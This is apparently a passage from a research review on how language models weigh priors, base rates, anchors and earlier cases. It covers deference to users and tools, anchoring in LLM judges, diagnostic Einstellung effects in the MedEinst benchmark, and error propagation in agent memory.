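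The weight a model gives its own view also depends on whether a user or a tool supplies the competing answer. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 against a user and from 0.00 to 0.44 against a tool, and was lower against the tool in all nine models. The small model Gemma-4-E4B gave its own view a weight of 0.60 against a user and zero against a tool. Models also accepted a user's wrong answer more often when it was introduced with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is", although a user can write the first phrase without having used a calculator. The median difference was about 18 percentage points.

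This deference helps a model on problems it can almost never solve alone and harms it on problems it can usually solve. Seeing a wrong answer close to the right one raised the model's success rate from 0.4% to 16% on the first kind of problem and cut it from 76% to 22% on the second.

Models defer even when they are able to check the case themselves. In separate trials, Kawada and Kellis asked models whether a proposed solution to a logic problem was valid. When the same models then had to solve the problem with that solution in view, they adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had correctly rejected. Their rejections were strong evidence about the case, but had almost no effect on their answers.

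A model that has to work out a base rate can get it badly wrong. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (Ilanyan and Jain) asked Llama-3.1-70B for 1,084 estimates of an opponent's hand in two-player poker. The deck determines how common each type of hand is, and the opponent's bets are evidence about the hand. The model gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%.

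The model's beliefs changed three to six times too much in response to the bets, but the correlation between these changes and the correct ones was only about 0.06. A regression slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads, so the weight on the evidence would be around 0.2 to 0.4. Someone who looked only at the size of the changes would conclude that the model overreacted to the evidence, when it was barely using it. The result comes from one model released in 2024, so it is more useful as a warning about measurement than as a description of current systems.

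Every language model learns one kind of base rate, which is how often each word occurs in text. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows that models lean on word frequency more as the context becomes vaguer, for example when a prompt asks for a place to visit in France rather than in Paris. This is sensible for predicting text but riskier for judging cases, because people write about some outcomes far more often than they occur. The older models in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* also had trouble recalling base rates from memory.

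### A record and a summary of it

A reviewer may see an agent's history as a log of 200 patches or as a note that 196 of them were good. If the patches are otherwise alike and their order doesn't matter, the log and the note contain the same evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat the two formats alike, using a coin in place of the agent.

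Some prompts listed 64 tosses one by one, and others gave only the number of heads and tails. Li and colleagues then added 16 new tosses to each version and measured how far the model's estimate moved. From this they calculated how many new tosses the old belief counted for, which should be 64. Suppose half of the old tosses were heads and 12 of the 16 new ones are. The estimate should rise from 50% to 55%. It would rise to 66% if the old belief counted for only nine tosses, and to just 52% if it counted for 151.

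Those two figures are the extremes for summaries among the nine open models tested. Full lists carried the weight of 20 to 53 tosses, and larger models came no closer to 64 than small ones. In five of the six models examined most closely, the same new tosses shifted the estimate by different amounts depending on whether the model had seen a list or a summary, even when both had produced the same starting estimate. The estimate shifted more after a summary in four of those models and more after a list in the fifth. A developer therefore can't correct for the difference with a fixed adjustment, and a reviewer whose memory holds only "196 of 200 good" may overreact to the next few failures or hardly react at all.

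The wording of the question also changed the result. Li and colleagues asked either for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or for the probability that the next toss would be heads, which have the same correct answer. One model kept to the rate stated in the prompt regardless of the observed tosses when asked the first question, but gave that rate only as much weight as 54 observed tosses when asked the second.

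They also tested something very close to judging by track record. They told each model that a source's earlier reports had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time, then gave it the source's forecast for the coin. A Bayesian would rely less on the 55% source from the start and drop either forecast once the tosses contradicted it. Only one of six models, Qwen3-32B, did both.

Reasoning largely solved the problem, at least for coins. Three of the open models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 old tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses, whether they were given as a summary or a list. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 weighted both forms at close to 64 tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55% to 73% of the weight of the list.

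### When evidence arrives in steps

Updating is also harder in a conversation, because the model has to use its posterior after each message as the prior for the next. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that models' updates are roughly Bayesian early in a game but become less so as it goes on.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters the result of one coin toss per turn for 100 turns. The smaller models underreacted to the tosses, and their predictions stayed too close to 50%. The larger ones told biased coins apart more clearly but often overreacted, predicting nearly all heads or nearly all tails when the tosses supported something more moderate.

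In another test, Samanta and colleagues showed models up to 50 film ratings from one person and asked them to identify which of four types of viewer the person was, then predict the person's rating of another film. They scored each answer by its distance from the Bayesian one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama was closer to the Bayesian answer than the 3-billion-parameter version on the type of viewer (45 against 61), but further from it on the predicted rating (53 against 28). Part of the distance arises because the models saw only average ratings for each type, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions. All seven models tested also belong to older generations. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer could judge an agent's reliability quite well and then fail to use that judgement when assessing the agent's next patch.

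### Base rates of social groups

Judgements that use base rates about groups of people can be accurate and still seem unfair. Cao and colleagues found in 2019 that people use such base rates themselves but condemn others for doing so. Vitali and Banaji repeated the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old, in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026).

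The first scenario given to GPT-4o and Claude described a man and a woman who work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. The models estimated the chance that the man was the pilot, then revised the estimate when given the information that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control. Both models came close to the posterior that their own figures implied. After some unrelated questions, a second scenario described Person X, who had learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice. The median ratings were 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude, compared with 3 to 4 for people in the original study.

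Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but it is partly defensible given the models' own estimates. In a separate experiment about doctors and nurses, the models nearly always estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that were true, anyone who had performed surgery would certainly be a doctor, so the man and the woman would be equally likely to be doctors and Person X would be wrong. The low marks for accuracy are consistent with this, though a 1 for intelligence is harsh for such a small mistake. The marks for fairness don't contradict the models' calculations, because someone can work out a group's base rate and still object to judging a person by it.

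An LLM judge that looks for copied essays shows how accuracy and fairness can conflict. Suppose that 10% of essays from one group of students are copied and 5% from another, and that the judge catches 90% of copied essays and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. A flagged essay is 67% likely to be copied if it comes from the first group and 49% likely if it comes from the second. If the school accuses a student whenever copying is more likely than not, it will accuse every flagged student in the first group and nobody in the second. Whether an honest student who is wrongly flagged gets accused therefore depends on their group.

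The gain in accuracy is very small. Over 1,000 essays from the second group, accusing nobody results in 50 mistakes, all of them copied essays that go unpunished. Accusing everyone whose essay is flagged would result in 52 or 53, mostly false accusations. Bayes' rule supplies these figures but doesn't settle whether avoiding two or three mistakes justifies treating students differently when the evidence against them is the same. Many legal systems forbid employers from treating people differently by sex or race for this kind of gain, even where the statistics are correct.

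Better evidence about the individual essay removes most of the conflict. If the judge wrongly flagged only one honest essay in 1,000, a flagged essay would be 99% likely to be copied in the first group and 98% likely in the second, so the school would have no reason to ask which group a student belonged to.

### Whether neglect or overuse is commoner

In these experiments, models more often give base rates too little weight than too much. Kawada and Kellis went beyond arithmetic and estimated the prior weight for 51 combinations of model and subject, including word problems and physics. Every estimate was between 0.13 and 0.69. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) examined why background knowledge helped reasoning models so little when they chose which experiments to run. The models gave too much weight to new data, and the first batch of results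 overrode most of their background knowledge.

Models overuse a prior mainly when they are given it as a finished number. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) kept a patient's current data fixed and told the model that the earlier estimate of the risk of needing a ventilator was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The new estimates rose and fell with the earlier one, and misleading earlier estimates made the new ones less accurate. Some influence is correct, since an earlier estimate may reflect information that the current data lack. But if it rests on data that the model can already see, using it again counts the same evidence twice. In the coin experiments, models also hardly moved from some stated rates and summaries, although they moved away from other summaries too easily.

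A model can avoid both faults when the prompt gives every number and the model can reason or run code. But reviewers of real work seldom have every number. They are likely to be given the sender's reputation as a finished figure, such as "98% of this agent's patches were fine", but they would have to think to look up the failure rate for changes to the login code. A model could then rely too much on the reputation and neglect the failure rate in the same decision, and both errors would make it more likely to accept the patch.

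## How an irrelevant or earlier number pulls a model's estimate

A number can pull an estimate towards itself even when it has no bearing on the answer. Psychologists call this anchoring, and the number is the anchor. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic 1974 experiment, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

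The anchoring index measures the strength of the pull as the difference between the answers divided by the difference between the anchors, here 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers differed by as much as the anchors did.

The index comes from a 1995 study by Jacowitz and Kahneman, which *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) describes. They asked 53 students to estimate 15 quantities without an anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentile answers to each question as the low and high anchors for 103 other students. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) puts the typical index for people at about 0.49.

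We can read the index as a weight. Suppose people average their own estimate with the anchor:

answer = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × anchor

Moving the anchor from 10 to 65 then moves the answer by 55w, so the index equals w.

### What weight an earlier score deserves

The wheel's number should get a weight of zero, because the wheel would have stopped at 65 just as often whatever the UN's membership. An earlier score for the same piece of work should get some weight. Suppose a judge would give an essay 4 out of 5, and another judge has already given it 2. If the two are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best estimate is about 3, so the earlier score should get a weight of 0.5. If the earlier judge's errors are typically twice as large, the weight falls to 0.2, because it depends on the square of the error. The weight should be lower still if both judges are the same model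 and tend to make the same mistakes, or if the author has since revised the essay. A score for a *different* essay by the same author is part of the author's track record and belongs in the prior.

A model should give a random number no weight, so experiments with random numbers are easy to interpret. But they don't measure how much weight a model gives to an earlier score. A model that gives a random number a weight of 0.1 might give an earlier score a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and whether that weight is too high depends on how good the earlier judge was.

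Anchoring also skews the result when someone later averages the scores as if they were independent. Suppose the first judge gives a 2 and the second would have given a 4 alone, but gives the earlier score a weight of 0.3 and so reports 3.4. The average is then 2.7 instead of 3, and the first judge has had 65% of the influence instead of half.

### Experiments with random numbers

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) repeated the wheel experiment on six small open models, all now old, with questions about other groups of UN members. He averaged all the answers from 0% to 100%, weighted by the probability each model gave them, instead of collecting answers. The median model's estimate differed by about 7 points between the anchors of 10 and 65, an index of 0.13.

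Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor contributed to the log probability of each answer, by comparing prompts with and without the anchor for every combination of the other prompt parts. The results sometimes differed from the estimates, as in GPT-Neo-125M, where a higher anchor usually raised the estimate but lowered the anchor's contribution. This can happen because the contribution is averaged over all 101 answers, so a number that made every answer twice as likely would raise the contribution without moving the estimate.

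An anchor's effect depends heavily on the model's existing knowledge. Bose tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and found a median anchoring index of 0 on general-knowledge questions but 0.90 to 1.01 on invented quantities, where it roughly repeated the anchor. Telling the model it was in an anchoring study didn't reduce the effect. Bose notes that repeating the anchor may be rational when it is the only number available. That defence applies only if the number could be informative, so it wouldn't justify repeating a number from a wheel.

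Confidence seems to protect a model's answer from anchors, whether or not the answer is right. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, cite earlier work by two of them which found that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, while unconfident models remain susceptible even when they are accurate. A reviewer that ignores a misleading number may therefore simply be confident, and one that has correctly found a flaw but is unsure about it could still be swayed by such a number.

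Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, directly compared random and informative anchors by using the same numbers for both. For 50 factual questions, the anchors were one and a half times the true answer and two-thirds of it, and the prompt attributed them either to a random-number generator or to a reliable source. When the prompt described the numbers as random, the average anchoring index (on a logarithmic scale) was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.95 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

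GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew too many of the answers for the test to work well. A model that knows the answer is right to ignore even a reliable source when that source is wrong, so the experiment shows little about how much weight a model gives an earlier estimate when it is unsure. Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, which cut Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20.

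### Where the pull arises in the network

Owusu and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that carry an anchor's influence. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, and began each prompt with an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine showing a low or high number. The control prompts had Xs in place of the number. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. After tuning, the shifts in the models' answers correspond to an anchoring index of roughly 0.34 for Qwen and 0.09 for Llama.

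Owusu and colleagues treated each network as components joined by connections, and ranked the connections by an estimate of how much each one helped the anchor compete with the correct answer. To test the ranking, they ran the control prompt, kept the activity on the top-ranked connections, and replaced all other activity with activity from the run with the anchor. If the ranking is good, keeping a few connections should be enough to restore the model's original preference for the correct answer.

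The best method restored 92% to 97% of that preference, averaged over selections of different sizes. Ranking whole components instead of connections restored only 36% to 71%, so the influence seems to lie more in the connections between components than in a few "biased" components. These connections were concentrated in the middle and later layers of Qwen and in earlier layers of Llama.

Low and high anchors acted mostly through the same connections. About two-thirds of the top 5% of connections overlapped, and those found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Connections transferred less reliably between the base and tuned versions. For low anchors, the base Qwen model's own top 5% restored 92% of the preference, but the tuned version's top 5% restored only 29% in the base model.

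A developer who wanted to weaken these connections would therefore have to find them again after further training. Weakening them might also reduce the influence that a useful earlier score ought to have. The experiment can't show whether such a score acts through the same connections, because all the anchors were irrelevant.

### More reasoning, or restating the number

Reasoning before answering helps models apply Bayes' rule when the prompt supplies every number, but it doesn't seem to reduce anchoring. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models management scenarios with and without an anchor. All seven models' answers shifted towards the anchor, by 16% of the answer scale on average, and the shift did not reliably shrink as the models reasoned more.

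The test covered only fairly short reasoning. Asking for more reasoning didn't always produce it, so Kraishan counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) each model actually used. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192, Claude Haiku 4.5 used up to about 800, and Qwen3 used up to about 3,400.

Kraishan also tried telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the anchoring effect. The result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), and anchoring rose in one model, DeepSeek-V3. Five questions are too few to settle whether the instruction works, since all five would move in the same direction by chance one time in 16. The instruction is easy to try, but even if the reduction is real, most of the anchoring remains.

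### Judges that see an earlier score

In many workflows a judge sees the score from a previous round. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more counts as acceptance. Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. Others also said that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a "prior score", which was really a random number below 4. The table shows how this extra information changed the average score and the acceptance rate:

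| Judge | Change in score | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4 |

The last two changes in acceptance could easily be due to chance, and none of these models is current. The pull also varied with the kind of work, averaging 0.05 points for code review and 0.28 to 0.34 points for creative writing, summaries and factual answers.

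Some reduction may be reasonable. The judges had no way to know that the prior score was random, and a real failing score for an earlier version is weak evidence against the new one. But then a 1.0 should lower the new score more than a 3.9 does. In a closer look at GPT-4.1 on one creative text, the size of the prior score made almost no difference. The average fell from 5.00 to about 4.36 whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, as if all that mattered was that the text had failed before. (Saying only that the text was a revision lowered the average to 4.80, and the attempt number may also have contributed.)

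The anchoring index would not detect this effect. It compares two anchors with each other, so it is near zero when both lower the score by the same amount. An experiment on judges therefore also needs a condition with no earlier score.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt, using GPT-4.1 and a single summary. The prior score lowered the new one by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, by 0.63 when the judge had to analyse each criterion separately before scoring, and by 0.46 when the prompt included an instruction to disregard prior scores. With that instruction, the size of the prior score stopped mattering, but the presence of a prior score still lowered the new one.

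When a model rates several qualities of the same text, its earlier ratings can also influence its later ones, as Stureborg and colleagues found in work cited by Valencia-Clavijo. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that when a model marks several qualities of an essay in one call, the marks reflect a common impression. Scoring each quality in its own call halved this effect.

Developers sometimes use an anchor on purpose. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes showing the judge a scored example of similar work so that it applies the scale more consistently. This is a legitimate use of an earlier score as long as the judge learns from the example what a 3 looks like and isn't simply pulled towards giving a 3.

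### When the earlier verdict is often right

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on real data from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had sorted 441 samples into three categories, and an older classifier had labelled the same samples. On the 222 that the classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 was right 22% of the time on its own but only 11% of the time when it saw the classifier's label. On the 219 that the classifier got right, the experimenters showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead, and its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%.

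This is a strong pull, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 gives such labels too much weight. Without seeing any labels, it was right on 215 of the 441 samples (49%), so it was no more accurate than the classifier. The experiment showed it only the classifier's wrong labels, and it gave 23 fewer correct answers when it saw them. Without labels, it also made 52 mistakes on samples that the classifier had labelled correctly. If seeing the correct labels had fixed more than 23 of those mistakes, showing it every label would have improved its overall accuracy.

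Even with the classifier's label hidden, GPT-4.1 would have been a poor second opinion. It repeated 82% of the classifier's mistakes when it saw the label and 66% when it didn't, because hiding the label prevents copying but doesn't remove the mistakes the two models share. When the two agreed with the label hidden, they were right only 53% of the time.

The warning to disregard earlier verdicts worked better here than on the summary. With the warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the samples the classifier got right was 74% whether or not it saw a wrong label. With step-by-step analysis, its accuracy was 68% without the label and 63% with it. Developers can't assume a warning that works for one task will work for another.

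### Scoring first and seeing the earlier score afterwards

The simplest protection is to leave an irrelevant score out of the prompt, as Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend. If the earlier score is useful, the judge can score the work before seeing it. The earlier score then can't affect the new one, so a gap between them is a real disagreement and a reason to look again. A program can then combine the two scores with a known weight. If the earlier judge's errors are typically twice as large as the current judge's, a new score of 4 and an earlier score of 2 combine to 3.6.

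Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test this order. Their prompts without a prior score show what score a judge would give first, but not whether it would change that score after seeing the earlier one. There is some reason to worry that it would abandon a correct judgment. In Kawada and Kellis's experiment with logic problems, models adopted nearly all the wrong solutions they had rejected in separate trials, although they couldn't see their own rejections.

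Jhang ran a similar test, asking four models for a single estimate before a list of five. In problems that required combining a base rate with evidence, this made no reliable difference to the average error. But the prompts contained all the information from the start, so a misleading number could affect the first estimate as easily as the later ones. Until someone tests whether it helps to get an estimate before showing the model the number, it is safer to store the judge's first score and have a program combine it with the other information than to let the judge revise it.

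## Cases that resemble earlier ones: diagnosis and agent memory

An earlier case can mislead a model much as an earlier number can. When a new case looks familiar, the reasoner first thinks of the answer that was right last time and may miss or explain away the one detail that should overturn it. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that people often reuse a familiar method when a simpler one would work. He gave them puzzles about measuring water with jars. In a typical puzzle, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the second jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several puzzles with this solution, people get one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3),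 but so does 23 − 3, which many people overlook. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet found in 2008 that experts are also affected. Chess experts who knew a familiar solution kept attending to it while they reported looking for a better one.

In Luchins's puzzles the familiar answer only wastes effort, but in medicine it can be wrong. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions in which a familiar pattern points to a bad answer. In one, a patient on blood thinners has symptoms that suggest a brain bleed but, according to the question, has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model tested, DeepSeek-R1, which is now old, scored 52%. The questions required only knowledge that a medical graduate should have. But they had no ordinary versions for comparison, so a wrong answer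 doesn't show that the model would have solved the familiar case.

### Pairs of patients with one decisive difference

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *MedEinst*. They built 5,383 pairs of patient cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair consists of an ordinary case and a changed version that differs only in the features that flip the diagnosis.

One pair of cases describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden, stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat, low oxygen and a family history of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The two cases differ only in his own medical history. In the ordinary case, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the changed case, he has had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs, and the correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery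 in the lungs. The model in this example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

The cases come from DDXPlus, a collection of simulated patients that gives the probability of each candidate disease for each patient. Chen and colleagues kept patients for whom the probabilities of the correct diagnosis and its closest rival differed by less than half a percentage point. A language model rewrote each patient's data as a first-person account, then replaced the features that pointed to the correct diagnosis with features of the rival. They kept a pair of original and changed accounts only if at least two of three other models agreed that the changed one pointed to the rival. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs, of which 96.1% met their standards.

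The main measure is the bias trap rate:

bias trap rate = (pairs where the model solves the ordinary case and repeats that diagnosis for the changed one) / (pairs where the model solves the ordinary case)

The denominator leaves out pairs in which the model couldn't diagnose even the ordinary patient.

GPT-5 solved 54.30% of the ordinary cases and solved both cases in 15.78% of the pairs. So of the roughly 2,920 pairs where it solved the ordinary case, it also solved the changed one in 29% (15.78/54.30). Its trap rate was 51.87%, which leaves 19% where it switched to a third disease. The same calculation for some of the other models gives this table, in which the last three columns are shares of the ordinary cases solved:

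| Model | Ordinary cases solved | Changed case also solved | Old diagnosis kept | Third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1% | 26% | 54% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5% | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 got the same share of changed cases right. Claude's trap rate, 42.98%, is much lower than GPT-5's because Claude more often named a third disease when it was wrong. Lingshu-7B has the lowest trap rate in the table and is the weakest at diagnosis. A low trap rate is therefore a good sign only if the model reaches the new diagnosis instead of a different wrong one.

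Chen and colleagues also used GPT-5 to classify the errors of three models, including its own, by how the decisive evidence was used in the written reasoning. In about 35% of GPT-5's errors, the evidence was missing from the reasoning. In 43% it was mentioned but not used enough, and in 22% the reasoning included a justification for discounting it, sometimes an invented medical mechanism. The 35% figure is the hardest to interpret, because a model's written reasoning may leave out information that affected its answer.

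The models may be better at recognising the new diagnosis than at finding it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were two of the three judges, so at least one of them accepted the new diagnosis in every pair. Yet when they had to make the diagnosis themselves, they reached it in only 29% and 20% of the pairs whose ordinary case they had solved. (The judges may also have agreed too readily with a diagnosis that someone else proposed, though the physicians' review suggests that this didn't happen often.)

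### Do stronger models have stronger blind spots?

Among models tested without extra machinery, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more ordinary cases than any other model, but both had trap rates above 50%. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models learn statistical patterns so well that they become overconfident in their first impression.

The published figures support this only weakly. Across the 15 models, accuracy on ordinary cases has a correlation of about 0.5 with trap rate, but also one of about 0.4 with the share of changed cases solved. Both can be positive because the weakest models so often name a third disease. Fifteen models are too few to be sure of either correlation, but the second is the one that matters to a patient, and it suggests that models that do better on ordinary cases also tend to solve more of the changed ones.

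Comparisons within model families don't show a consistent effect of size either. The trap rate fell from 54% in Qwen3-14B to 43% in the 32-billion- and 235-billion-parameter versions, but rose from 37% in the smaller Lingshu model to 54% in the larger one. In Kim and colleagues' test, larger models in the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI families generally did better.

Chen and colleagues' choice of pairs is a further problem for their explanation. If a strong prior makes a model overlook new evidence, the effect should be greatest when the familiar diagnosis is much more probable than its rival. But they chose patients for whom the two were almost equally probable. The models' priors may differ from those in DDXPlus, since the models learned medicine from other texts. Trap rates were high for diseases that are easy to mistake for more common conditions, such as pulmonary embolism and early HIV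 infection, which supports this possibility. Testing the explanation properly would require pairs in which the gap between the priors varies.

Near-equal probabilities also help explain why even GPT-5 solved only 54% of the ordinary cases. If DDXPlus's figures are accurate, the ordinary patient's symptoms barely favour one diagnosis over the other, and even a perfect doctor would be right only about half the time, so solving the ordinary case is weak evidence of competence. A model that ignored the distinguishing features and preferred one disease in each pair would solve about half of the ordinary cases and have a trap rate of 100%. It would be failing to use the evidence, but not necessarily because it relied especially heavily on familiar patterns.

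Some of the repeated diagnoses may be defensible. A past clot makes an embolism more likely, but a young smoker with a family history of collapsed lungs could still have an embolism, and a doctor would order a scan. The model's estimate can shift a lot without changing its diagnosis, so asking for probabilities would show whether the changed feature moved the estimate in the right direction by a reasonable amount.

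### A remedy that makes the model look for conflicts

Chen and colleagues' remedy, ECR-Agent, makes a model follow a fixed procedure. First, the model lists up to five candidate diagnoses from its first impression. Separately, it summarises the case without assuming any diagnosis and marks each observation as present, absent or not mentioned. This summary is meant to record the decisive feature before the model favours a diagnosis and overlooks it.

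Next, the program builds a graph for each candidate that links the patient's observations to what it has stored about the disease. It searches medical databases for features that distinguish the candidates and labels each one as matching or conflicting with the patient. It then works backwards, asking what else should be there if the disease were the right one. If an expected feature is missing, the model rereads the case, and if the feature still doesn't turn up, the candidate loses points:

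score = w₁ × matches − w₂ × conflicts − w₃ × missing features

Finally, the model is given its first impression, the graphs and scores, and similar solved cases, and it chooses a diagnosis. The store of solved cases and the disease graphs come from 853 training cases with known answers. When the agent misdiagnosed a training case, GPT-5 gave it feedback for up to three rounds, and the program saved the reasoning only if the agent reached the correct diagnosis.

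The results with Qwen3-32B as the underlying model were:

| Version | Ordinary cases solved | Changed case also solved | Old diagnosis kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40.25% | 29% | 43.46% |
| With the reasoning procedure | 55.49% | 36% | 38.32% |
| With stored experience as well | 69.49% | 35% | 33.75% |

As before, the last two columns are shares of the ordinary cases solved. The procedure made the model better at correcting itself. The stored experience added another 14 percentage points on ordinary cases but didn't raise the share of changed cases solved. It lowered the trap rate because the agent gave more third diagnoses. But the agent solved the ordinary case and then kept the old diagnosis in 23% of all pairs, up from 17%, because it now solved many more ordinary cases.

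ECR-Agent also had the training cases, the databases and GPT-5's feedback, which the model alone did not. MDAgent, a system in which copies of the same model debate in different roles, solved far fewer ordinary cases (30%), but when it solved the ordinary case in a pair, it solved the changed case the same 35% of the time.

The score has a weakness too, because it counts features without measuring how strongly each one favours a disease. In the chest-pain case, ECR-Agent reached the right answer partly through bad arguments. It marked down the collapsed lung because the account mentioned no scan, although doctors need a scan to confirm an embolism as well. It also wrongly treated the earlier clot as ruling out a collapsed lung. A likelihood ratio would have been more informative, because it would measure how much more common a past clot is among patients with an embolism than among patients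 with a collapsed lung.

### Agents that look up similar tasks

ECR-Agent's store of solved cases is one form of agent memory. An agent with memory saves what it did on each task and, when a new task arrives, looks up relevant records, usually by similarity. To measure similarity, a program turns each task description into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then finds the records whose vectors are closest to the new task's and gives them to the agent as examples.

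A search like this measures overall resemblance, which may depend very little on the detail that decides a case. The descriptions of the two chest-pain patients differ in a single line, so a search for the second patient would probably return the first as an excellent match.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that worked this way, mostly running on the now old GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience following. It isn't an error in itself, because similar tasks often have similar answers, but it makes the quality of the stored records very important. The agents started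 with the same memory and then followed different rules about what to add:

| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that an LLM judge approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that the true answer confirmed | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored every attempt performed worse than agents that stored nothing new. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to error propagation: the agent copies a mistake from a stored record, then stores its own attempt, and may copy the mistake again on the next similar task. To test this, they let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. Performance improved at once, and when the agent stored every attempt, the advantage of the corrected examples grew over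 time. Only the correctness of the examples differed, so this is good evidence that errors in memory cause later errors.

Most real agents can't reproduce the last row of the table because they don't have the true answer. They would have to rely on something like the LLM judge, which helped greatly with hospital records but made the driving agent perform worse than adding nothing did.

Some records were poor guides even to tasks that closely resembled them, a problem Xiong and colleagues call misaligned experience replay. Their solution was to delete a record if, after an agent had retrieved it several times, the average score on those tasks was low. This works only if the scores are accurate. When the scores came from the true answers, deletion raised accuracy from 39% to 43% on hospital records and from 63% to 68% on network attacks. When they came from the LLM judge, accuracy on network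 attacks fell from 61% to 53%.

### Correct memories of a different situation

An accurate memory can still mislead a model. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,050 conversations in which earlier turns establish a method, rule or belief that doesn't suit the final question. Some closely resemble Luchins's puzzles. In one, a model solves several problems by making 24 from four numbers with ordinary arithmetic, then has to make 24 from 4, 1, 1 and 1, which requires a factorial (4! × 1 × 1 × 1). Gemini 3 Flash Preview found this solution when given the final problem alone, but missed it after the earlier problems.

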